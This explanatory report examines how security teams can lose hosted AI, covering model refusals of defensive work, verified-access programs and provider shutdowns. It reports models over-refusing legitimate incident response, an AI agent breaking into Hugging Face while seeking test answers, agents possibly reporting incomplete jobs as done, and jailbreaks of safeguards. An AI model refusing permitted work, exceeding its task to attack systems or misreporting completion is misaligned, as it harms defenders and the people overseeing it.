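# How cyber defenders can prepare to lose access to hosted AI

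## What do security teams use hosted AI for, and how can they lose it?

Security teams in companies and governments now do part of their work with large language models, AI systems that read and write text and can also search records and operate other software. Most teams use models that a handful of companies run on their own servers and offer over the internet. The teams can use these models only as long as those companies are able and willing to provide access.

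Access to hosted AI failed twice in the summer of 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both came back about three weeks later. In July, safety filters on hosted models blocked requests from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while it was investigating a break-in. Its staff moved the analysis to a model on their own hardware, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

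### From alert to repair

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team that watches an organization's systems and responds to signs of attack. Some organizations staff their own, and others hire an outside firm for part or all of the work.

A security team's work begins with an alert or a report from a user. Programs on laptops and servers, network sensors and a central log database called the SIEM (security information and event management system) check activity against rules for suspicious behavior and raise an alert when something matches. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey for the training organization SANS, found that alerts from individual machines trigger a response in 86% of security operations centers (SOCs), automated SIEM alerts in 78% and reports from users in 77%.

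Language models have a modest role at this first step. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC workers, and many doubted that a model should generate alarms at all. A SOC can produce millions of log entries a day, too many to feed to a language model, and the interviewees wanted alarms to follow fixed rules. Narrower jobs suit the models better. One interviewee's SOC used a model to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters, and Hugging Face used one to separate real signals from routine noise, which is how it noticed the July break-in.

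The next task is triage, in which an analyst looks at each alert and either closes it as harmless or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysts work through tens of thousands of alerts a day and that confirmed break-ins make up a negligible share of them. A needless escalation only wastes a colleague's time, but if an analyst closes an alert about a real attack, it may never get a second look and the attacker carries on.

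Most of the effort in triage goes into fetching information. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers took jobs as analysts in a large university's SOC during a study of about fourteen months. For a typical alert about a suspicious internet address, they looked up the address's reputation, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, found out which device had been using that machine's network address at the time, and identified the device's owner. Each lookup depended on the one before. They spent a small fraction of the time deciding whether the alert was a real intrusion, and much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

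In triage, teams now hand this fetching to AI agents, language models that can choose and run their own searches. How well they do it depends heavily on the software around the model. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded logs from a four-day attack scenario and gave five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, often because the agent treated an empty search result as a sign that all was well. The researchers then used the same model to build a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, though it also sent more alerts to human analysts. Nearly all the attack alerts came from noisy scanning of websites, so these miss rates are weak evidence of how well either approach would detect a stealthier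 intruder.

If an alert turns out to be real, the team has to work out how the attacker got in, which machines and passwords the attacker reached, and whether the same traces appear elsewhere. In a crisis, AI saves the most time on this work. Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and rebuilt the sequence of events in hours, rather than the days it would have expected. In ordinary weeks, AI helps with smaller tasks. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees used models to turn plain questions into the SIEM's query language, make sense of logs from unfamiliar devices, and summarize reports on new threats.

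Containment means stopping an attacker from going further, for example by cutting a machine off from the network, locking an account or blocking an address. Practitioners disagree about letting AI do this unsupervised. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that automated action was too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the job, including handling alerts about an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

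The last step is repair. After its break-in, Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced passwords and access keys. Language models can help find and fix faulty code. In its June statement, Anthropic called this an everyday use among defenders. Models also draft the incident report, which analysts tend to dislike writing.

### How many teams use it, and for how much of the work

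Surveys from 2026 give very different answers, mainly because their questions differ. Crowley found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's work, while the other 43% used them informally. A second SANS survey, which covered 536 practitioners, found that active use had risen from 50% to 78% in a year (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). The most common use was investigating incidents (47%), followed by spotting anomalies and automated response (39% each).

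Questions about agents, or about full deployment, get lower numbers:

- The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint found that 25% of security teams actively used AI agents and 20% were running a closed pilot, while another 20% had no plans to try them, as reported by Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*.
- Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs, put full production use at 39%, according to Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*.
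- Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, from another vendor, has 40% of respondents deploying AI and 56% evaluating or piloting it.

Security vendors ran or sponsored all of these surveys. Google and Microsoft, for example, helped sponsor the SANS AI survey (SANS, 2026). Judging by these surveys, about four teams in five use some AI, and between a quarter and two fifths have built it into daily operations.

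Estimates of how much work AI takes over are even rougher. Prophet Security's respondents reported that an investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, and those who used AI said it had cut that time by about a third. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues estimated a time saving of 30% to 50% for the analysts who used their AI assistant most. They compared measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took. When analysts consulted the assistant on a ticket, they reused its findings in the closing report more than 90% of the time. But a person still has to resolve about two thirds of threats (Woollacott, 2026, *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*).

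For most teams, losing AI today would mean slower work. In Bromiley's survey, 11% of AI users (roughly 9% of all respondents) called AI mission-critical, meaning that its failure would do massive damage to their security. That share may understate the problem, because SOCs were already struggling to keep up before they used AI. Dropzone's survey found that teams never investigate 55% of their alerts, and only 2% of organizations fully investigate every one. A team that has used AI to get through more of its backlog has no spare people to take over when the AI stops. One of Bromiley's respondents also warned that a team that stops practicing will "lack the skills to address the security issues" when the AI fails.

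### Hosted, open-weight and self-hosted models

A language model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or of a cloud company. Customers send it requests over the internet through a website, a programming interface or another product. The developers of the best-known hosted models, such as Claude and the models behind ChatGPT, keep the weights private. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face turned to in July, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A self-hosted model runs on hardware that the defender owns or controls.

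A team can use an open-weight model without hosting it. If the team rents the model on another company's servers, it has more choice of models and may avoid the developer's safety filters, but it still depends on that company and an internet connection. Only running a copy on the team's own hardware removes that dependence.

Even so, most teams choose hosted models. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 19 of whom used public commercial services in their SOC. Bromiley's respondents most often named Microsoft Copilot (53%) and ChatGPT (42%), ahead of custom in-house models (34%) and open-source tools (32%).

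Security teams use hosted AI partly because the processors that large models need are expensive, and a buyer can wait months for them, according to Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco. Few security teams employ anyone who can keep a large model running. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees added that they had neither the data nor the expertise to train a model for their own needs. Until recently, the best hosted models were also much better at reasoning and writing code than any model a team could download. Cisco Talos judges that open-weight models have since closed most of that gap in reasoning.

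All but one of the security managers Thurner and colleagues interviewed distrusted the providers of hosted AI, and almost all thought that running models in-house would easily solve the problem of leaked data. Managers seem to choose hosted services anyway because they are convenient. Running AI in-house doesn't always require much hardware. The university SOC's assistant ran on a single Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop-sized AI computer, and no sensitive information left the university's network. But the assistant had a limited job, and the SOC had researchers on hand to build and maintain it.

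Many teams also depend on hosted models indirectly, through vendors' products. Crowley found that the most common approach to AI, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product without customizing it. Such a product may send its requests to another company's model, running on a third company's servers. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* (2026) points out that trouble at any of these layers can spread to the rest. A SOC may not know which model its alert tool uses until the tool stops working.

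### Four kinds of loss

In a refusal, the model or its provider declines to carry out a request. Some refusals are explicit, but a busy analyst can easily miss one that comes as a deliberately vague answer or a silent switch to a weaker model. A government can also cut off access through an order or a sanction, and a company can do so by closing an account or withdrawing a model. An outage is a technical failure. In a compromise, an attacker has broken into the provider. The service may keep answering, but the team can no longer trust the answers or safely send it anything.

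| Kind of loss | Typical warning | Typical duration | What it hits | Reconnect or disconnect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None; the team learns of it when a request fails | Until the team rewords the request, changes model or gets the provider's permission | One task or one kind of material, such as attack code | Stay connected and send the blocked task to another model |
| Decision by a government or company | From hours to months | Open-ended; about three weeks after the June order | One model, a provider's whole range, or every user in a country | Reconnect if access returns, but plan as if it will not |
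| Outage | Usually none | Usually hours | Everything that runs on the failed service, including other vendors' products | Reconnect once the service is stable |
| Compromise | None; notice may come days or weeks after the break-in | Days to weeks, until the provider can show that the service is clean | Everything the team has sent to the provider or connected to it | Disconnect at once, replace access keys, and return only after checks |

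The times for outages and compromises are rough expectations, not measurements. Those for decisions rely on a single well-documented case. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and announced the shutdown the same day. Its other models stayed online, so teams that had relied on Fable 5 could switch to an older one. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Another order could cover more models or last longer.

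Refusals, which look like the mildest of the four losses because everything else keeps working, are most likely in the middle of an incident. That is when a team handles most of its attack code and records of an attacker's commands, the material most likely to set off a safety filter. Cisco Talos notes that each refusal then sends the analyst back to doing the work by hand.

An outage and a break-in at the provider can look the same to an analyst at first, because in both cases requests may fail before the provider has explained why. In an outage, it makes sense for software to keep retrying until the connection returns. After a break-in, though, the same software could resume sending logs and passwords to a system that the intruder still controls, so someone on the team has to find out which has happened before letting it reconnect.

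## Why do hosted models refuse defenders, and what does a refusal cost?

Hosted models refuse defenders because investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, and the provider usually has little else to judge by. The refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate system that screens its traffic.

### Trained refusals and safeguard classifiers

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. Its developer then trains it on example conversations and rewards the kinds of answer it wants, including refusals of dangerous requests. This training builds the tendency to refuse into the model's weights. Nobody can read a list of forbidden topics from the weights, so the developer can only test how the model responds and train it again. A team that downloads an open-weight model also gets its trained refusals, so it may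 still encounter some when running the model itself.

A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests, and often answers, for signs of misuse. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, the classifier blocks the exchange or sends it elsewhere. The provider can move that threshold without retraining the main model. A lower threshold catches more attackers, but also more people doing nothing wrong.

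Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with classifiers of this kind covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. The cybersecurity classifiers covered writing attack code as well as other stages of a break-in, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic had tuned them to be cautious and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said that under 5% of sessions triggered any classifier.

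That figure is weak evidence about security teams because it averages over all of Fable 5's users, most of whom presumably never ask about malware. It also counts a session with one handover the same as a session in which every request was handed over.

Handing a request to an older model is less disruptive than blocking it, and the older model's answer is often good enough. But the older model may also refuse. An automated tool, which may send hundreds of requests in a row, may also fail to pass on the notice of the switch. The analyst would then get a finished report without knowing that a weaker model wrote the hardest parts.

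### Why an investigator looks like an attacker

Suppose an analyst finds an unfamiliar program that restarts every time a server reboots. Security workers call this persistence. The analyst might ask a model, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" An attacker who wanted to build the same feature into new malware could type exactly the same words. The example comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers.

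A longer request doesn't necessarily make it clearer whether the user is a defender or an attacker. To work out which passwords an intruder stole, a model has to read the commands used to steal them. To explain what a piece of attack code does, it has to describe how the code works, which someone would also need to know to reuse it. Anthropic acknowledges that the same queries can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from a criminal.

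To find out what triggered the refusals, Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict from a request whether a model had refused it. They scored the programs on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A program given a numerical summary of the request's meaning scored 0.827. One given only whether the request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, little better than chance. Evidently the models were responding to more than keywords. They had learned to refuse requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, as many ordinary defensive requests are.

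Even an accurate filter would mostly block legitimate requests, because they far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

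### Refusals during live incidents

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 9 to July 13, 2026. Of roughly 17,600 attacker actions, 7,677 occurred on Saturday, July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The attacker was an AI agent. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes in an article for SANS that the record was cluttered with the agent's monologues and with test code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). The responders couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, and they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

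Hugging Face wanted AI to put the events in order, find traces that would reveal the attacker elsewhere, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, it had to send hosted models large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and remnants of the channel the attacker had used to control the machines, and this material set off the providers' safeguards.

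The company didn't name these models in its first account, on July 16. In its July 27 technical report, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Fable 5's classifiers handed flagged requests to an Opus model, but this probably wouldn't have helped the investigation, since Opus had also refused much of the work.

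Hugging Face saw another benefit in switching to GLM-5.2, because the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's own machines. A team that tries a hosted model first can lose that benefit even if the model refuses, because the team has already sent the data to the provider. Anthropic, for instance, keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse.

Hugging Face said, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

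Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that a team can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged during an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). If a provider suspended a flagged account, the team would lose the whole service, not just help with one task. Delangue has a commercial interest in the argument because his business is built on open models, and the account of the refusals comes from his own company.

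A similar case followed in October at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool. Attackers broke into an online service where some of its customers store the access keys to their AI accounts. They reached 1.4% of the service's users and ran up charges of as much as $1,700 for some of them. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) presents the attack as a repeat of what happened to Hugging Face. On October 18, OpenCode's founder, Dax Raad, posted that an AI model had been "non-stop trying to attack our systems for the past 48 hours". *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (InternetUA, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, states that the team had to keep its own defensive AI agents running around the clock. The article adds that companies struggle to fend off large AI-driven attacks without verified access, in which a provider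 loosens its safeguards for defenders it has checked.

OpenCode is probably closer to the typical victim than Hugging Face, which works with open models every day. Few other companies could have switched models in the middle of an investigation.

### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refuse defenders, which can't be judged from two incidents. They used 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore came from a legitimate defender, usually one under pressure. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024. The researchers counted three kinds of response as refusals: flat denials, denials with an explanation or a deflection, and generic advice with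 no usable detail.

The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied even more by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (tightening a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about finding vulnerabilities and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis.

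Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of those that didn't. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which the students said they were on the defending team or had permission, against 11.6% of those without such statements. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the technical task the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements seem to have caused part of the difference.

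Campbell and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the models refused more often when users justified their requests. A justification may mark a request as sensitive, or the models may have learned that attackers often claim to be security researchers. Anyone can make that claim and the model can't check it, which is a reason to ignore the claim but not to refuse more often because of it.

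The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorization. That figure deserves little weight because the study's other percentages imply that only about ten of the roughly 120 requests with attack vocabulary also mentioned authorization.

A bigger problem is how the researchers counted refusals. A program marked an answer as a refusal if it contained even one telltale phrase. In a check on 200 answers, the program flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers flagged 35%. The researchers therefore treat their rates as upper limits, but say that the patterns still hold. That is less certain for the ranking of tasks, because the telltale phrases included "potentially malicious", which a good answer about a suspicious file is more likely to contain than one about firewall settings. Some of the gap between malware analysis and other work may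 therefore come from the counting method.

The result for log analysis seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience, since its staff also wanted to analyze a log. The difference is probably that the students' questions about logs had little in common with the language of attack, whereas Hugging Face was submitting a record of an actual attack, including the code. Whether a model refuses probably depends more on what a team has to paste into the request than on what the team calls its task.

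The models have also changed since 2024. Fable 5 has classifiers that cover offensive security work in general, which could push refusals above the rates in the study. But newer models may be better at distinguishing an investigation from an attack. The study's percentages are best read as evidence that refusals fall unevenly on defensive work, not as a prediction of how often a current model will refuse.

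### What a refusal costs

The time lost to refusals depends on how often a model refuses and how much slower the work is without it. If a model refuses a share *p* of the steps in a job, and each refused step takes *k* times as long by hand, the whole job takes 1 + *p*(*k* − 1) times as long as it would with no refusals.

For incident response, the study gives *p* = 0.189. If refused steps take ten times as long by hand, the whole job takes 1 + 0.189 × 9 = 2.7 times as long, so a four-hour analysis takes nearly eleven hours. About 70% of that time is spent on the refused steps, which make up less than a fifth of the total.

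The factor of ten is an assumption. Hugging Face said that AI did in hours what usually takes days, which gives the assumption some support, but only for one very large log. For routine work, Prophet Security's respondents reported that AI saved about a third of the time, so manual work takes about 1.5 times as long.

| Share of steps refused | Manual work takes 1.5 times as long | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
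|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% (all requests in the study) | 1.06 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 18.9% (incident response) | 1.09 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 34.3% (malware analysis) | 1.17 | 4.1 | 10.9 |

*How many times as long the whole job takes, compared with a job in which the model refuses nothing.*

On a normal day, refusals add only perhaps a tenth to the work. They become a serious problem when a team is using AI for something that people could do only very slowly, such as reading thousands of log entries during an attack. A team that has met refusals only in routine work could easily underestimate that problem.

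The estimate of 2.7 could be too high. If the study's program overcounted refusals in incident response by as much as human readers found in their check, the true rate would be about 13% and the job would take 2.2 times as long. The estimate could also be too low, because the formula ignores the time analysts lose on failed requests. If each failure takes as long as a successful step, the job would take 2.9 times as long.

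The formula also treats refusals as evenly spread, which they probably aren't. In the study, requests similar to a refused one were refused 32.7% of the time, against 12.3% for requests similar to an accepted one. An investigation full of attack code may have most of its steps refused, while another runs without trouble.

An analyst who gets a refusal can do the step by hand, but an unsupervised AI agent may skip it and carry on. Campbell and colleagues warn that the agent could then report the job as complete while the system is still exposed. If models refused 18.9% of steps at random, an agent would have only a 12% chance of finishing a ten-step investigation without a refusal. Software that runs these agents needs to record every refusal and show it to a person.

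None of this measures actual harm. Campbell and colleagues say they compared each student team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result, so the study can't show whether refusals made any team lose. Hugging Face's comparison of hours with days is between AI and manual work, so it doesn't isolate the time lost to refusals. The calculation also assumes that people do the refused steps by hand. If another model can take over those steps at the same speed, defenders lose only the time it takes to switch, which is why preparation makes such a difference.

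### The providers' case for broad safeguards

Anthropic argues that a model as capable as Fable 5 could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper. It expects criminals to work hard to get around any protection because they stand to profit, and narrow safeguards would leave gaps for them to find. The company chose to release the model quickly with filters that were too strict and relax them later. It says the alternative was to keep the model from the public for longer, which would also have denied it to most defenders.

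Criminals use hosted models. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies by giving vague prompts to Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which together carried out most of the campaign. In an attack that began in late September, someone used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies. According to Forlini's October article, the attacker's use of DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful breach.

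These cases support the providers' claim that attackers want to use hosted models. The cases also show that safeguards on these models let serious attacks through, while similar safeguards stop legitimate investigations.

It is less clear how well Fable 5's own safeguards work. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking them, and in more than 1,000 hours testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial, and the US government's June order followed reports of a jailbreak in the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says that perfect protection is probably impossible and that it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch.

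The Hugging Face break-in also partly supports the providers' case for refusals. The attacking agent ran on models that OpenAI was testing with their cybersecurity refusals turned down, so the incident gives some idea of what such models can do with fewer restraints. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that the same kind of safeguard OpenAI had loosened for its test then hindered the cleanup. Normal refusals might not have prevented the attack, though, because nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. They broke in while looking for the answers to a test.

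Critics reply that attackers can use other models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that attackers can get open models of similar ability, which are cheaper but may be harder to set up. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models don't refuse. He also pointed to 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reportedly fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this was one developer's claim.

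Resolving the dispute depends on how far hosted models are ahead of open ones, which varies by task. If only the best hosted model can find and exploit a certain kind of flaw, then blocking that work denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere, at least until open models catch up. The September attacker was willing to pay for Claude Code, which suggests that hosted models still offer criminals something extra. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, which was good enough to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Blocking a hosted model from doing the same analysis takes little away from attackers, and it can delay a defender by hours during an incident.

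There is a good case for strict safeguards on requests to create new attacks, but a much weaker one for requests to read the records of an old attack. Providers can't separate the two perfectly, because someone who asks for an explanation of an exploit may want a working copy. Putting a log in order or listing stolen passwords carries less of that risk, so these tasks seem a sensible place to start loosening the safeguards.

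Safety tests usually measure how often a model helps with something harmful. Campbell and colleagues propose that developers also measure how often it refuses people with a legitimate purpose, how much that disrupts their work, and whether it responds sensibly to evidence of authorization. That evidence would have to come from outside the conversation, since an attacker can copy anything a defender types.

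## Does verified access for defenders solve the problem of refusals?

Under verified access, a security team proves who it is and describes its work, and the provider loosens the safeguards on its account. A team that arranges this in advance will probably meet fewer refusals during an investigation. But the team still depends on the same provider, and it can lose its approval over something as small as a lapsed subscription.

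### The two main programs

OpenAI calls its program Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, makes some general-purpose models less likely to refuse defensive work. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds models OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. This tier is meant for work such as penetration testing and red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In early September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces.

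Anthropic's equivalent had a single level of access until October 6, 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now describes three.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking fixes | Identity or business check; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key | None published |
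| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on | None published |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, multi-factor login | Two days |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Proof of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Two weeks, but currently longer |
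| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government | None |

Most SOCs need only Blue or Defense Access. Both cover incident response and malware analysis, two of the tasks on which Campbell and colleagues found high refusal rates. Anthropic's tiers all include the same models but differ in which requests the safeguards allow. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models a team can use.

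An organization that applies for Daybreak first proves its business identity to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI then does its own review, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a company's own red team to document the company's security program, name its leader and show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the review continues.

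Anthropic began by choosing the defenders itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because of its hacking ability. The first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Another 150 organizations joined in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Glasswing members are now moving to Specialized Access.

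Defenders can now apply for access without waiting for an invitation, but the AI companies still decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new center of power in the security industry. Location can also limit access, since OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

### What OpenAI's test measured

In August 2026, OpenAI published a test of how often its models answer advanced security requests (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model in Daybreak Red, answered 95.0% of them, and an older specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue.

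Blue appears to make almost no difference here, but the test covered work that Blue isn't meant for. The requests involved chaining several exploits together, getting past login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine. One published example was a request for a program that avoids a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Red teams may need such a tool, but a SOC analyst putting a log in order or working out which passwords an intruder stole doesn't.

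Blue removes the outside safeguards that screen GPT-5.6 Sol's traffic, but leaves the refusals trained into the model. Removing those safeguards raised the answer rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, so the model's training must have been enough to cause nearly all of the refusals. OpenAI reached 95% by training a different model.

The outside safeguards may cause a larger share of the refusals on ordinary defensive work. If so, Blue would help much more there. OpenAI published no comparable figure for log analysis, malware analysis or incident response, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Blue users may still get some refusals on these tasks, because investigators sometimes need to ask how an exploit works.

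The answer rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported that Sol "succeeded" in 1.5% of the requests, but OpenAI was measuring whether the models would respond. In a separate test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol. OpenAI thinks this was because the specialist model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A team with Red access therefore has reason to keep using a general-purpose model for some work.

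### Why approved teams still get refusals

Approved defenders often can't use their access until someone turns it on. In Daybreak, an administrator has to enable it for particular staff or projects, and the change can take 10 to 15 minutes. Anyone who signs in to Codex with a ChatGPT account must then turn on a separate setting before making a request. Anthropic's access starts automatically on its smaller plans, but an administrator has to assign it on Enterprise and API accounts. A responder who finds the access off during a night-time incident may have to reach an administrator before using it.

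How much verified access reduces refusals also depends on the model. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models with reduced refusals for Blue users. GPT-6.1 Sol, Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organization has Red. A Blue team that upgrades to the newest model can therefore get more refusals than before. Anthropic's program loosens safeguards for recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Fable isn't listed, so a team that uses it would have to switch models to benefit.

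Software that switches to a newer model can also lose the reduced refusals without anyone noticing. Some earlier OpenAI models defaulted to a customer's highest approved tier when a program didn't specify one. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, the default is standard safeguards.

Both companies warn that they may block legitimate work even when defenders use the right model and settings. OpenAI distinguishes blocks by safeguards outside the model from refusals by the model itself, and either can still happen after approval. A September approval email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the approval to one account and the uses the applicant had described. The email was sent under the program's old single tier, but its limits are a good reason to mention incident response and malware analysis explicitly in an application.

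An outside firm that runs a client's SOC or handles its incidents needs more than its own internal approval for that work. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service, which it aims to process in about a week. The firm's staff must operate the model themselves and give the client only finished work. OpenAI sends such firms to a partner program, and *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that only the partner has access to the model.

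Clients can get some of the benefit through these partners' products without being verified themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who can receive only a suggested patch or an alert has little chance to steer the model toward an attack. Such products work well for scanning code but are less useful in an investigation, where the next question depends on the last answer.

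Data retention rules may keep some teams out. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its program so it can look for misuse, unless the organization already has an exemption. Without one, teams that use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can't join, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety alerts. OpenAI handles retention separately, so a team that needs its data deleted has to arrange that as well. A legal department is unlikely to settle these questions quickly during a break-in.

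### How a team can lose its approval

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Administrative mistakes can also cut off access. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, and on Anthropic's API accounts every administrator counts toward the limit. If a team adds too many colleagues during an emergency, all its workspaces lose Red Team Access until the team is back under the limit. Defense Access has no default user limit, so it is safer for a response team that may need to grow.

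Individual Daybreak users can lose approval by letting a paid plan lapse or removing their only hardware key. Someone who has lost every way of signing in can start account recovery with a saved recovery key, but then has to wait 48 hours. OpenAI has also removed Blue access from some individual accounts because of an error in its verification process. It apologized and invited those users to reapply, but did not promise to approve them.

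A team with valid approval can still lose access when a model is retired. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, on February 1, 2027. Tools that still request that model will then stop working. The replacement may answer a different set of requests, so the team will have to test it as well as change the model's name in the software.

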